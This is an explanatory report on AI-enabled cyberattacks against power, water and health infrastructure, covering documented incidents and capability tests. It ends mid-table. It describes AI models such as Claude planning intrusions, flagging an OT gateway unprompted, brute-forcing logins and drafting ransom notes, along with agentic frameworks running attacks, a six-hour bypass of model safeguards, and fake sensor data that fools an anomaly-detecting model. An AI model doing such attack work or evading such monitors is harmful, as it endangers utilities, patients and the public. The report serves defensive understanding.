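# AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure

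## What the threat is and the attacks it is measured against

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems and services, such as power, water and health care, whose loss would seriously harm a society. Governments define it slightly differently. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre counts drinking water, electricity, communications, transport and financial networks, and internet connectivity among the country's critical sectors (NCSC, 2023). Criminals and governments were breaking into the computers these services depend on, and sometimes shutting the services down, well before AI could help them. AI models can now write attack code, search for weak points and carry out parts of an intrusion. It is hard to say how much this adds to the danger, because many of the attacks that alarm people in 2026 closely resemble attacks that people carried out without AI.

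An electricity or water company uses information technology (IT), the ordinary computers, networks and data behind tasks such as email, billing and personnel files. It also uses operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) handle much of this monitoring and control, running equipment such as pumps and valves. A PLC at a water tower repeatedly runs a short stored program that reads the tank's level and starts or stops a pump accordingly. Staff monitor the process on an operator screen, often from miles away. An attacker who corrupts the IT causes the company to lose data and money, while one who corrupts the OT can make the tank overflow or run dry.

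Uplift is what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Only one of these outcomes happens in a real attack, so anyone measuring uplift must estimate the other from the group's earlier record, from what comparable groups have done, or from an experiment in which only some participants get the AI. The history of attacks without AI is therefore part of the measurement.

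### Attacks using AI, attacks on AI, and AI that fails by itself

Discussions of AI and infrastructure often conflate three dangers. The first is an attack using AI, in which AI does or speeds up part of the attacker's work. The target may be a decades-old pumping station with no AI in it. The second is an attack on an AI system, in which an attacker manipulates or disables AI that the operator relies on, possibly with tools that involve no AI. The third is AI failing without an attacker. For example, a model that forecasts electricity demand, trained on mild winters, may badly underestimate demand during a freeze and leave the grid short of reserves. The US Department of Homeland Security has organised its guidance around this division, which is useful because the remedies differ. Ordinary network security is the main protection against attackers who use AI. Operators worried about manipulated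 models need independent checks on the models' data, and those worried about unreliable models need testing and staff who can run the plant without them.

Attacks on AI systems are the least familiar of these, and a water utility makes a good example. Suppose the utility trains a model on months of normal readings from its tanks, pumps and valves. The model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each set of readings and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error works as an alarm. If $x_i$ is the reading from sensor $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the rebuilt value, the software alerts staff when

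$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 > \theta$$

for some threshold $\theta$. An attacker who wants to overfill a tank has no need to break into the model. With control over some of the sensor feeds, the attacker can search for false values that keep the error below $\theta$ while the water rises. Crude fakes tend to fail, because the sensors that the attacker does not control stop agreeing with the ones that the attacker does. Careful fakes can work. Erba, Taormina and colleagues, in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), concealed attacks in this way from detectors trained on water distribution data.

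The attacker in this example already has write access to sensor data inside the plant. So an attack on a monitoring model usually comes late in an intrusion, to hide it, after the attacker has done most of the work of a conventional attack. As exceptions, someone could tamper with the training data at a supplier, or slip instructions to an AI agent (an AI model that plans steps, uses tools and acts on the results towards a goal) that the operator has allowed to change settings.

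The main official guidance on AI inside OT is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in several other countries, including the UK, Canada and Germany, issued it in December 2025. They ask operators to learn how AI fails, consider whether a given task needs AI at all, decide who is accountable for it, and build in human oversight and failsafes. The agencies think that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. They also favour designs that send data out of OT to the model without giving the model a standing connection back in. For the overfilled tank, an equivalent precaution is a cheap float switch wired straight to the pump, which stops the overflow whatever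 the model outputs.

### What a disruptive attack demands

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee, 2015) describes an attack on industrial equipment as two operations. The attacker first breaks in, much as in ordinary espionage, then develops, tests and delivers something that works on one particular plant. A finer division has five stages: entering IT, moving into OT, understanding the process, causing a physical effect, and keeping operators from recovering.

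Break-ins to IT networks are common. A stolen password or a deceptive email is often enough, and criminals buy and sell this kind of access. How easily an intruder can then reach the OT network depends on how well the operator has separated the two. An intruder who finds an engineer's remote-access credentials can sometimes use them to cross over, which takes patience more than rare knowledge.

The expertise needed to understand the physical process has been scarce. A PLC's memory is a list of numbers, and the list may not show which number sets the chlorine dose and which counts the hours a pump has run. The attacker has to work this out from stolen drawings, by watching for weeks, or with the help of somebody who has run such a plant. Causing a chosen physical effect is even harder, because industrial sites have interlocks, relays and relief valves to prevent dangerous states. An attacker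 who wants reliable damage generally has to rehearse on similar equipment. Alspach (2026) likewise writes in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that OT has required expertise and effort that often deterred hackers.

Keeping operators from recovering is partly easy and partly hard. Any competent criminal can erase the hard drives in a control room, but it is much harder to stop a crew that can drive to the substation and close the breakers by hand. Many attacks have got no further than this stage.

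An attacker who wants disruption of any kind, and does not much mind which, can leave stages out.

### The record without AI

The attacks on Ukraine's grid come closest to the full sequence. In December 2015 hackers cut power at three regional distribution companies within about half an hour. Western governments later tied the hackers to Russian military intelligence. The hackers had entered by email the previous spring, stolen credentials for the control networks and studied the companies' control software. On the day of the attack, they opened breakers through the operators' control systems. They then corrupted the devices that relayed commands to the substations, erased workstations and flooded a call centre with calls. Crews restored power by hand.

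A year later the same hackers struck a transmission substation near Kyiv with Industroyer, malware built to send commands in the protocols that grid equipment uses. This attack was more ambitious than the first but had less effect. Joe Slowik of the security firm Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had also meant to disable protective relays, the devices that cut power before equipment burns out, so that operators would cause lasting damage when they restored power. That part failed because the attackers, a well-resourced state team with a year's experience of Ukraine's grid, made coding mistakes in the last and hardest stages of the attack.

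The May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline required no expertise in operational technology (OT). A criminal group got into the company's IT through an old remote-access account protected only by a password, and deployed ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers never reached the pipeline controls, but the company shut down the pipeline for fear that they might, and drivers emptied filling stations across the south-eastern United States.

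Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group, gained access to infrastructure networks but caused no disruption. In 2023 NCSC warned of Chinese state-sponsored activity in US critical infrastructure networks and of the risk that the same methods could work worldwide. In February 2024 US agencies and their allies judged that the group was positioning itself on IT networks so it could move into OT and disrupt it in a crisis. The group used stolen credentials and tools already on the victims' machines, which left little for defenders to find.

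The two health attacks of 2024 caused widespread harm by disrupting IT systems alone. Change Healthcare processes insurance claims and prescriptions for much of the US health system. Criminals entered through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication and encrypted the company's systems, so pharmacies could not confirm coverage and hospitals went unpaid. Synnovis runs blood testing for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. When it was attacked, hospitals could no longer match donated blood to patients quickly and had to ration the blood types that are safe for almost anyone. King's College Hospital later acknowledged that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to one patient's death.

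The figures below come from company testimony to the US Congress, from NHS England, and from official and industry investigations.

| Attack | Preparation | People or services affected | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | More than six months inside the companies' networks | About 225,000 customers without power | Up to six hours for supply, months for the control systems |
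| Ukraine, December 2016 | Months of access, plus purpose-built malware | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption | About an hour |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | About eight days from entry to ransom demand | A pipeline carrying some 45% of the East Coast's fuel | Five days to restart |
| Volt Typhoon, public since 2023 | At least five years of access at some victims | No known disruption | None needed for services |
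| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Nine days from entry to encryption | Claims and prescriptions nationwide, and the data of about 190 million people | Weeks for the main services, about nine months for the last |
| Synnovis, June 2024 | Not public | More than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures postponed | Months |

The attacks in this table that took more effort did not consistently do more harm. The operations that required the most skill cut power for hours, while criminals with a password and about a week disrupted fuel and medicine for days or months. AI could therefore add to the threat in two ways. If it supplies the scarce engineering knowledge, it would let more groups carry out attacks that few have ever managed. If it only makes ordinary intrusions easier and more frequent, it can still do great harm, because ordinary intrusions already have.

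### The July 2026 attacks on US water systems

In the last days of July 2026, attackers began locking US water utilities out of their own programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The PLCs were reachable directly from the internet, so the attackers didn't have to break into an office network and move from there into operational technology (OT). CISA (2026) traced part of the problem to cellular modems that operators, suppliers or contractors had installed at remote sites and might never have documented, and told even utilities with mature security to check their external connections. The attackers changed the PLCs' passwords, which locked out staff, and their network addresses, which disconnected the devices from the operators' screens. Changing the passwords required no knowledge of the equipment the PLCs controlled.

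The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an alert on 30 July, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, with effects that included loss of pressure and flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated ground water can seep into the pipes. The severity of the effects depended largely on whether the programmable logic controller (PLC) only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. The agencies also noticed that third parties had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked on one customer could work on another. At least one organisation found altered control programs at several sites, which is more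 serious tampering than a changed password.

CISA recorded boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone. By 4 August, the attacks had reached at least a dozen states, according to ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026), though its sources knew of no widespread disruption to supply or treatment. Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, a summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

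The best-known figure comes from CISA, which observed attackers targeting more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector in July 2026, as TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* and other outlets reported. Each "system" in that count is an exposed piece of control equipment. One utility may own several, and an attacker may target one without disrupting it. For scale, the United States has about 152,000 public water systems, where "system" means a supplier, according to CBS News in *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*.

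Iran is probably responsible, but the public evidence is incomplete. On 22 July, five days before the first of these reports, seven US agencies updated an advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It attributes a campaign against PLCs, under way since at least March, to an Iranian-affiliated group. That campaign was in some ways more skilful. At one victim, the attackers loaded a program that kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. However, the advisory covers earlier incidents and different PLC models from those in the 30 July alert. CISA, the FBI and the EPA did not name an attacker on 30 July. A few days later, ABC News described Iran as the prime suspect, without official confirmation.

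Analysts outside government have been firmer about who was responsible. Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), a set of charts for the think tank CSIS, treats the attacks as Iranian and prepared over months. On 30 November the security company Palo Alto Networks published Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), a study of a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 4 December, Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) attributed the earlier water attacks to that group without qualification. Technical evidence partly supports this. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of the Unit 42 study, reprints five attacker-controlled server addresses, all of which appear in the agencies' list of 22 July. The overlap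 links CyberAv3ngers to the campaign that began in March, but does not by itself link the group to the lockouts of late July. Unit 42 may also have started from the agencies' list, so the match may not be independent evidence.

Officials have not established that AI played any part in the July lockouts, and neither alert of 30 July mentions it. Three weeks later, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers, which are a different make from those attacked in July. The agencies judged that these attackers were still scouting targets and developing their methods, and did not connect this activity with the July lockouts. In October, after the summer attacks, researchers at the company Recorded Future found AI tools on servers that CyberAv3ngers' operators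 probably used, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). The researchers had not confirmed any specific misuse.

Attacks like those of July 2026 had happened before, so their number and the fact that they hit real equipment do not show that AI made them possible. In a campaign that began in November 2023, CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 PLCs and similar devices in the United States, some of them at water utilities. That number and CISA's count for July 2026 measure different things, so they do not give a growth rate. If attacks did increase, each of three other factors would have contributed even if AI gave the attackers no uplift. The seven agencies attribute the recent escalation to the hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel. Contractors had built many of the networks alike. And if CyberAv3ngers was responsible, it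 had spent 18 months assembling rented servers with commercial engineering software, and needed no malware of its own.

AI may still have helped. A script written by a model can look much like one written by a person, and a changed password doesn't show how the attacker chose the target. To demonstrate uplift, an investigator would need evidence that AI did a particular task, and some reason to think that the group could not have done it as well, as fast or as often without AI. Records of an attacker's exchanges with a model, like those from the intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, can provide evidence of what AI did. Judging whether it improved the group's abilities also requires knowing what the group could do before.

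## What AI has added in documented attacks

Records of what AI did in an attack come mainly from security companies that recover the attacker's files and from the companies that run the models, which review the accounts the attacker used. Most statements about uplift still rest on an analyst's judgement. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's models from December 2025 to August 2026, looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. There is good evidence that AI has added speed and scale to attacks on infrastructure. The most detailed evidence on whether AI helps attackers get deeper, from IT towards OT, comes from a water utility in Mexico.

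### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and the utility that provides water and drainage to the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials in late February and asked Dragos to help analyse the intrusion at the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Gambit counted nine government agencies among the victims, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* puts the number at 11, excluding the utility.

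The attackers used two commercial AI products. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and revised the attack tools. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured output in Spanish. The attackers set the tasks, and Gambit found that they had broken into several of the other victims by hand.

The attacker got into the utility's IT in January and told Claude to gather intelligence across the internal network. While cataloguing the network, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between OT and the office network and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Claude recognised what the gateway was and rated it a valuable target, although the attacker had not asked it to look for OT and had shown no real knowledge of the subject. It noted that the login page required only a single password,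 studied the manufacturer's documentation, and compiled a list of likely passwords from factory defaults and details specific to the utility. It then tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into OT by any other route.

The attack therefore ended while the attacker was trying to move from IT into OT. Claude never had to work out how the utility's pumps and valves behaved or how to cause harm with them. The Monterrey attack doesn't support a claim as broad as that of think-tank analyst Ari Ben Am, who told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need specialised knowledge of OT. Recognising a commercial gateway is among the easier parts of that knowledge, because the manufacturer publishes documentation for it, whereas nobody publishes a guide to a particular plant. Claude's help with this easier part still mattered, because within hours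 it pointed out the server to an intruder who had come for personal records and might have passed over it.

In an attack analyzed by Dragos, Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, which became the attacker's main tool inside the compromised networks, and kept repairing it as parts failed. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut work of this kind from days or weeks to hours. The tools used techniques that were already public, and Dragos concludes that AI reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed but gave the attacker no new capability against operational technology (OT).

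That conclusion is credible, partly because Dragos sells OT security and would have more to gain from a frightening one. The time estimate is less certain because the analysts based it on their experience of other intrusions, not on a comparison with the same attacker working without AI. The finding also dates quickly, since one of the models was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and attackers now have access to much stronger ones. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, similarly describes AI-enabled attacks as not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but warns utilities that they have less time between a break-in and an attempt on their OT.

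### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

The attackers in the US advisory of August 2026 targeted Siemens S7 PLCs that operators had left reachable from the internet, so they didn't need to go through an office network. According to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, they located the devices with commercial scanning services and used AI to turn public information about known flaws into working scripts. The scripts build on free industrial software and are disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. They can read and change a PLC's memory, its settings and the program that runs the equipment. The attackers concentrated on manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

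The agencies judge that all of this was probably reconnaissance and preparation, with the attackers learning how their targets were set up and refining their methods against particular models of PLC. The agencies observed them writing to PLC memory as well as reading it, possibly to test what they could do, but report no physical effect. The advisory mentions halted production, damaged equipment and safety incidents only as possible results of unauthorised access.

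Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests OT security, called the reported activity the first half of an attack and said the second half would take little effort. He is probably right about crude disruption, since the July lockouts of water utilities took little more than changing passwords and network addresses. An attacker who wanted a particular result, such as a dangerous chlorine dose, would still have to understand the plant and get past its safety devices.

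The agencies also state that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. They give no measurements, and they don't explain how they established that AI wrote these ones. Their claim is compatible with Dragos's finding of no new capability. A script that exploits a known flaw through existing software adds nothing to what skilled attackers could already do, but it does help attackers who could not have written it themselves.

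### State hackers before 2026

OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) is an early record of government-linked hackers consulting a model about industrial equipment. OpenAI banned accounts that it believed belonged to the Iran-linked group, which had attacked PLCs at US water utilities the year before. It based that attribution on information from a source it considered credible. The users had used the model to research industrial control systems, default passwords and possible targets, and had asked it for help with debugging and scripts. Across all the misuse it had found that year, OpenAI saw no "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create new malware, SC Media reported.

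A year later, state hackers were using models for much more of their work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes a Chinese group that used Claude at nearly every stage of an operation in Vietnam. The targets included major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. It is less clear how far the group got. According to The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware*, a secondary summary, Anthropic judged that some of the attacks succeeded, but Anthropic's own announcement of the report (2025) mentioned only an attempt to compromise telecommunications infrastructure.

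Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations and breached several. AI carried out 80–90% of the work, while people selected the targets and supervised the main points of escalation, according to TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage*. The targets included chemical manufacturers, technology companies, banks and government agencies, according to Firstpost's *China launched ‘highly sophisticated’ AI-led espionage campaign*. The 80–90% figure doesn't measure how much AI added to the group's capabilities, because the group might have done the same work by hand with more people or more time.

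### Agentic offensive frameworks

By autumn 2026 attackers could download ready-made software that divided the work in much the same way. CISA calls such programs agentic offensive frameworks. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents break it into steps, run hacking tools, read the results and choose what to try next, often against many targets at once. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source framework that works with any AI model. Its developer released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises a break-in to check its own defences.

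Attackers took up ARTEX within weeks. In October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign that stole data from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but it kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count doesn't measure the number of attackers.

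*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that a China-state aligned group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, had used ARTEX AI agents since at least September against hundreds of organisations, including energy and chemical companies. Over four days in October, the group tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations, with up to 2,900 failed attempts a minute. More than 151,000 attempts failed, and the campaign was unsuccessful. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) adds that nearly 98% of the activity targeted accounts that were already locked.

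The group did better the next day, when it had stolen credentials as well as speed. The credentials were for a backup service from ConnectWise, an IT management company, and the service had standing access to customers' cloud accounts. The AI agents used them to try to enter more than 2,250 customer environments. Microsoft connected the campaign to Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published. It said that most of the group's targeting failed, but that the group had gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations", sometimes less than three hours after first choosing the target. Microsoft gave no total. Greig lists energy among the industries the group breached, so infrastructure operators were probably among the victims. The access Microsoft described was to cloud accounts, which are IT systems.

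The other group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days from 17 October. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group ran ARTEX on the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second commercial model. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) explains that CrowdStrike could follow the work closely because the attackers' control server intermittently exposed its target files and the agents' transcripts. A human operator directed the agents at decision points, such as by telling them to extract administrators' passwords or check which machines had security software. In one intrusion, the operator supplied authentication keys that the victim had not replaced since 2022.

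CrowdStrike confirmed that the campaign's attackers were active inside nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor and explored the network, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). The company also told a reporter that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were confirmed as compromised or showed moderately convincing signs of it. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives this larger figure as the number compromised. Nine is the safer figure for intrusions that went beyond entry. The targets included telecommunications providers in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines, and US organisations in the nuclear sector. It is unclear which of these, if any, were among the nine, or whether the nuclear organisations operate reactors.

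The gain in speed is easier to see. Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations, said that attackers working by hand typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while those using ARTEX could exceed 1,500. This rate measures activity rather than success, since an agent can waste commands much as Storm-0940 wasted password attempts. Even so, an operator who can run many intrusions at once can tolerate a high failure rate. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks with AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of that increase may reflect investigators learning what to look for.

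CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), issued on 30 November, names ARTEX and four similar tools. The agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It found that the frameworks let attackers work faster and against more organisations, using familiar techniques on the same vulnerabilities. It therefore gives conventional advice: taking systems off the internet, installing updates, requiring stronger logins and separating networks. CISA did not count the incidents or separate attempts from break-ins. Its spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered breaches, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

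The FBI's notice of 5 December warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). That wording covers far more than power and water, so it doesn't show how many utilities were targeted. The FBI did list energy, health care and telecommunications among the sectors that attackers had targeted with ARTEX since August.

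The bureau published no incident count and named no victims. It has also argued that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets. That may be true, but the best-documented campaigns come from experienced state groups. In the documented campaigns, people still chose the targets and oversaw the work.

### Extortion of health care organisations

The documented case most relevant to hospitals is a 2025 extortion campaign in which a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) reports that the campaign hit at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, before Anthropic closed the accounts. According to Anthropic, Claude scouted for targets, collected passwords and helped to break into networks. It also chose which data to steal, used the victims' financial records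 to suggest ransom amounts, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal directed the operation and threatened to publish the data if the victims didn't pay.

The case shows one criminal getting into many organisations with a model doing work that might otherwise have needed a team. The criminal did not encrypt the victims' systems, so it is not an example of AI shutting down a hospital. The attacks on Change Healthcare and Synnovis did their widest harm by putting systems out of action, whereas a hospital whose records have leaked can still run its blood tests. However, an intruder who can copy a hospital's files is often well placed to encrypt them too.

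The encryption software is also within reach of less skilled criminals. Anthropic found someone using Claude to develop ransomware for sale, and judged that this person could not have built its core parts without the model. The company did not observe widespread use of the product, according to The Day After AI. It is reasonable to expect more hospital ransomware, but neither case is enough to estimate how much more. Incident response firms reported 30–100% more breaches in November 2026 than a year earlier, but that range covers all kinds of victims and attacks, and the firms did not attribute a specific share of the increase to AI.

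### Physical disruption

No agency or company that investigated these attacks has confirmed that the use of AI led to physical disruption. The attack in Monterrey failed before it reached OT, the Siemens attackers were still preparing, and the two ARTEX campaigns were espionage.

Other attacks have had physical effects, but there is no good evidence that they involved AI. The clearest example is the July attacks on US water systems. Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly broke into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown. The shutdown did not affect Britain's wider power supply, according to a Telegraph report cited in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). As of late August, the type of plant and the devices the hackers reached were still not public. Sabin discusses the water and power plant attacks as part of a trend that AI is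 accelerating, but the experts quoted in the article describe what AI does for attackers in general, and none of them identifies a task that AI performed in either case. Sabin also links the AI-written Siemens scripts to the water attacks, a connection that the agencies' advisory does not make.

The lack of a confirmed case may partly reflect a lack of records. Investigators learned of Claude's role in Monterrey because they had the attacker's files, and of Vapor Panda's methods because its server leaked. A utility that finds its PLCs locked may have no such records.

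## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

Investigators have not confirmed any physical disruption that involved AI, yet many people who protect industrial plants expect AI to make such attacks much more common. Their argument needs four premises:

1. A shortage of expertise and labour used to limit attacks on infrastructure.
2. AI now supplies both.
3. Attackers can turn access to a network into physical disruption.
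4. Defenders cannot adapt as fast as attackers.

A weak premise anywhere makes the conclusion weaker. If attackers never lacked expertise, for instance, a cheap supply of it changes little.

### Expertise and labour used to limit attacks

Obscurity gave much industrial equipment some protection. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint points out that only 12 of a given system may exist in the world. An attacker who spent weeks learning it could not reuse the work elsewhere, so the effort was seldom worthwhile. Harry Thomas, a founder of the OT security firm Frenos, told Alspach that attackers can now get from AI what they might once have had to learn from an engineer.

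Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief now at the device security company Finite State, doubts that expertise mattered so much, saying that many attacks on OT have not required "anything particularly novel". Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) supports the claim in its title, but also notes that the Iranian-affiliated campaign against US PLCs needed no exploit, because the attackers used the manufacturers' own configuration software. Anyone could have done the same to exposed PLCs for years, so a shortage of experts can't be what kept most of them safe. Motive probably explains more. Criminals earn more by encrypting a hospital's files than by flooding a pumping station, and governments often prefer to keep their access for a crisis, as Volt Typhoon apparently did.

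McConnell still expects AI to do harm by increasing the volume and pace of "run-of-the-mill attacks". A small group cannot examine thousands of utilities by hand, even if each one is easy to attack. The premise is therefore sound if it covers both the shortage of labour that limited crude attacks and the shortage of expertise that limited precise ones. Lack of motive also limited both kinds, and AI does not change that.

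### AI now supplies both

Samuel Linares, who leads operational technology (OT) security at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach that the new models can guide "even someone that doesn't know anything about OT" into doing very dangerous things in OT systems.

Two years ago the evidence was much weaker. In April 2024 Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois tested AI agents on 15 known vulnerabilities. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when it could read a public description of the flaw, but only 7% when it could not, because it could rarely find a flaw for itself. Later that year, the group got better results without descriptions by having one agent plan the work and assign it to specialised agents. In November 2024 Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers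 fixed it before it reached an official release.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, found that in 2023 models could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began completing tasks that typically need ten years' experience or more. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding at 73% of expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

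AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Those two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test set is too easy to show their limits.

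An intrusion takes many such tasks in a row, so AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the network had no defenders, and AISI had already given the model a way in.

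AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy. Despite the name, it simulates the IT of a fictional research company and contains no industrial equipment. It has much stronger security, and AISI planted no route for the models to find. AISI (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models solved the range on every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

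The result addresses only part of the objection. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limitations AISI acknowledged. The machines ran automated protection, but neither people nor AI responded to alarms. AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

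AISI also tested the models without the misuse safeguards that ordinary users face, but those safeguards have been unreliable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a method that bypassed all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, though OpenAI later updated them.

Attackers can also run open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider can close their accounts. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed well below the frontier in a joint British and American assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Even so, TechInformed reported that it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. A capability that only vetted users have today may therefore be available to anyone within a year.

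There is strong evidence for this premise in attacks on IT and in labour generally. Linares's claim about people who know nothing about OT goes further, because it holds only if a model can supply what they lack at a real plant.

### Attackers can turn access into physical disruption

Tests of AI on industrial systems produce three kinds of result. The first is a plan, which is a series of steps that ought to work. The second is an exploit on a test device, which shows that one of the steps works on one piece of equipment. The third is a completed attack, which carries out the whole series in a simulation or at a real plant.

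The company Frenos ran the largest published test of planning, and *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports the results. Frenos gave 10 models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to plan how to achieve particular objectives. The models made 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan.

| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
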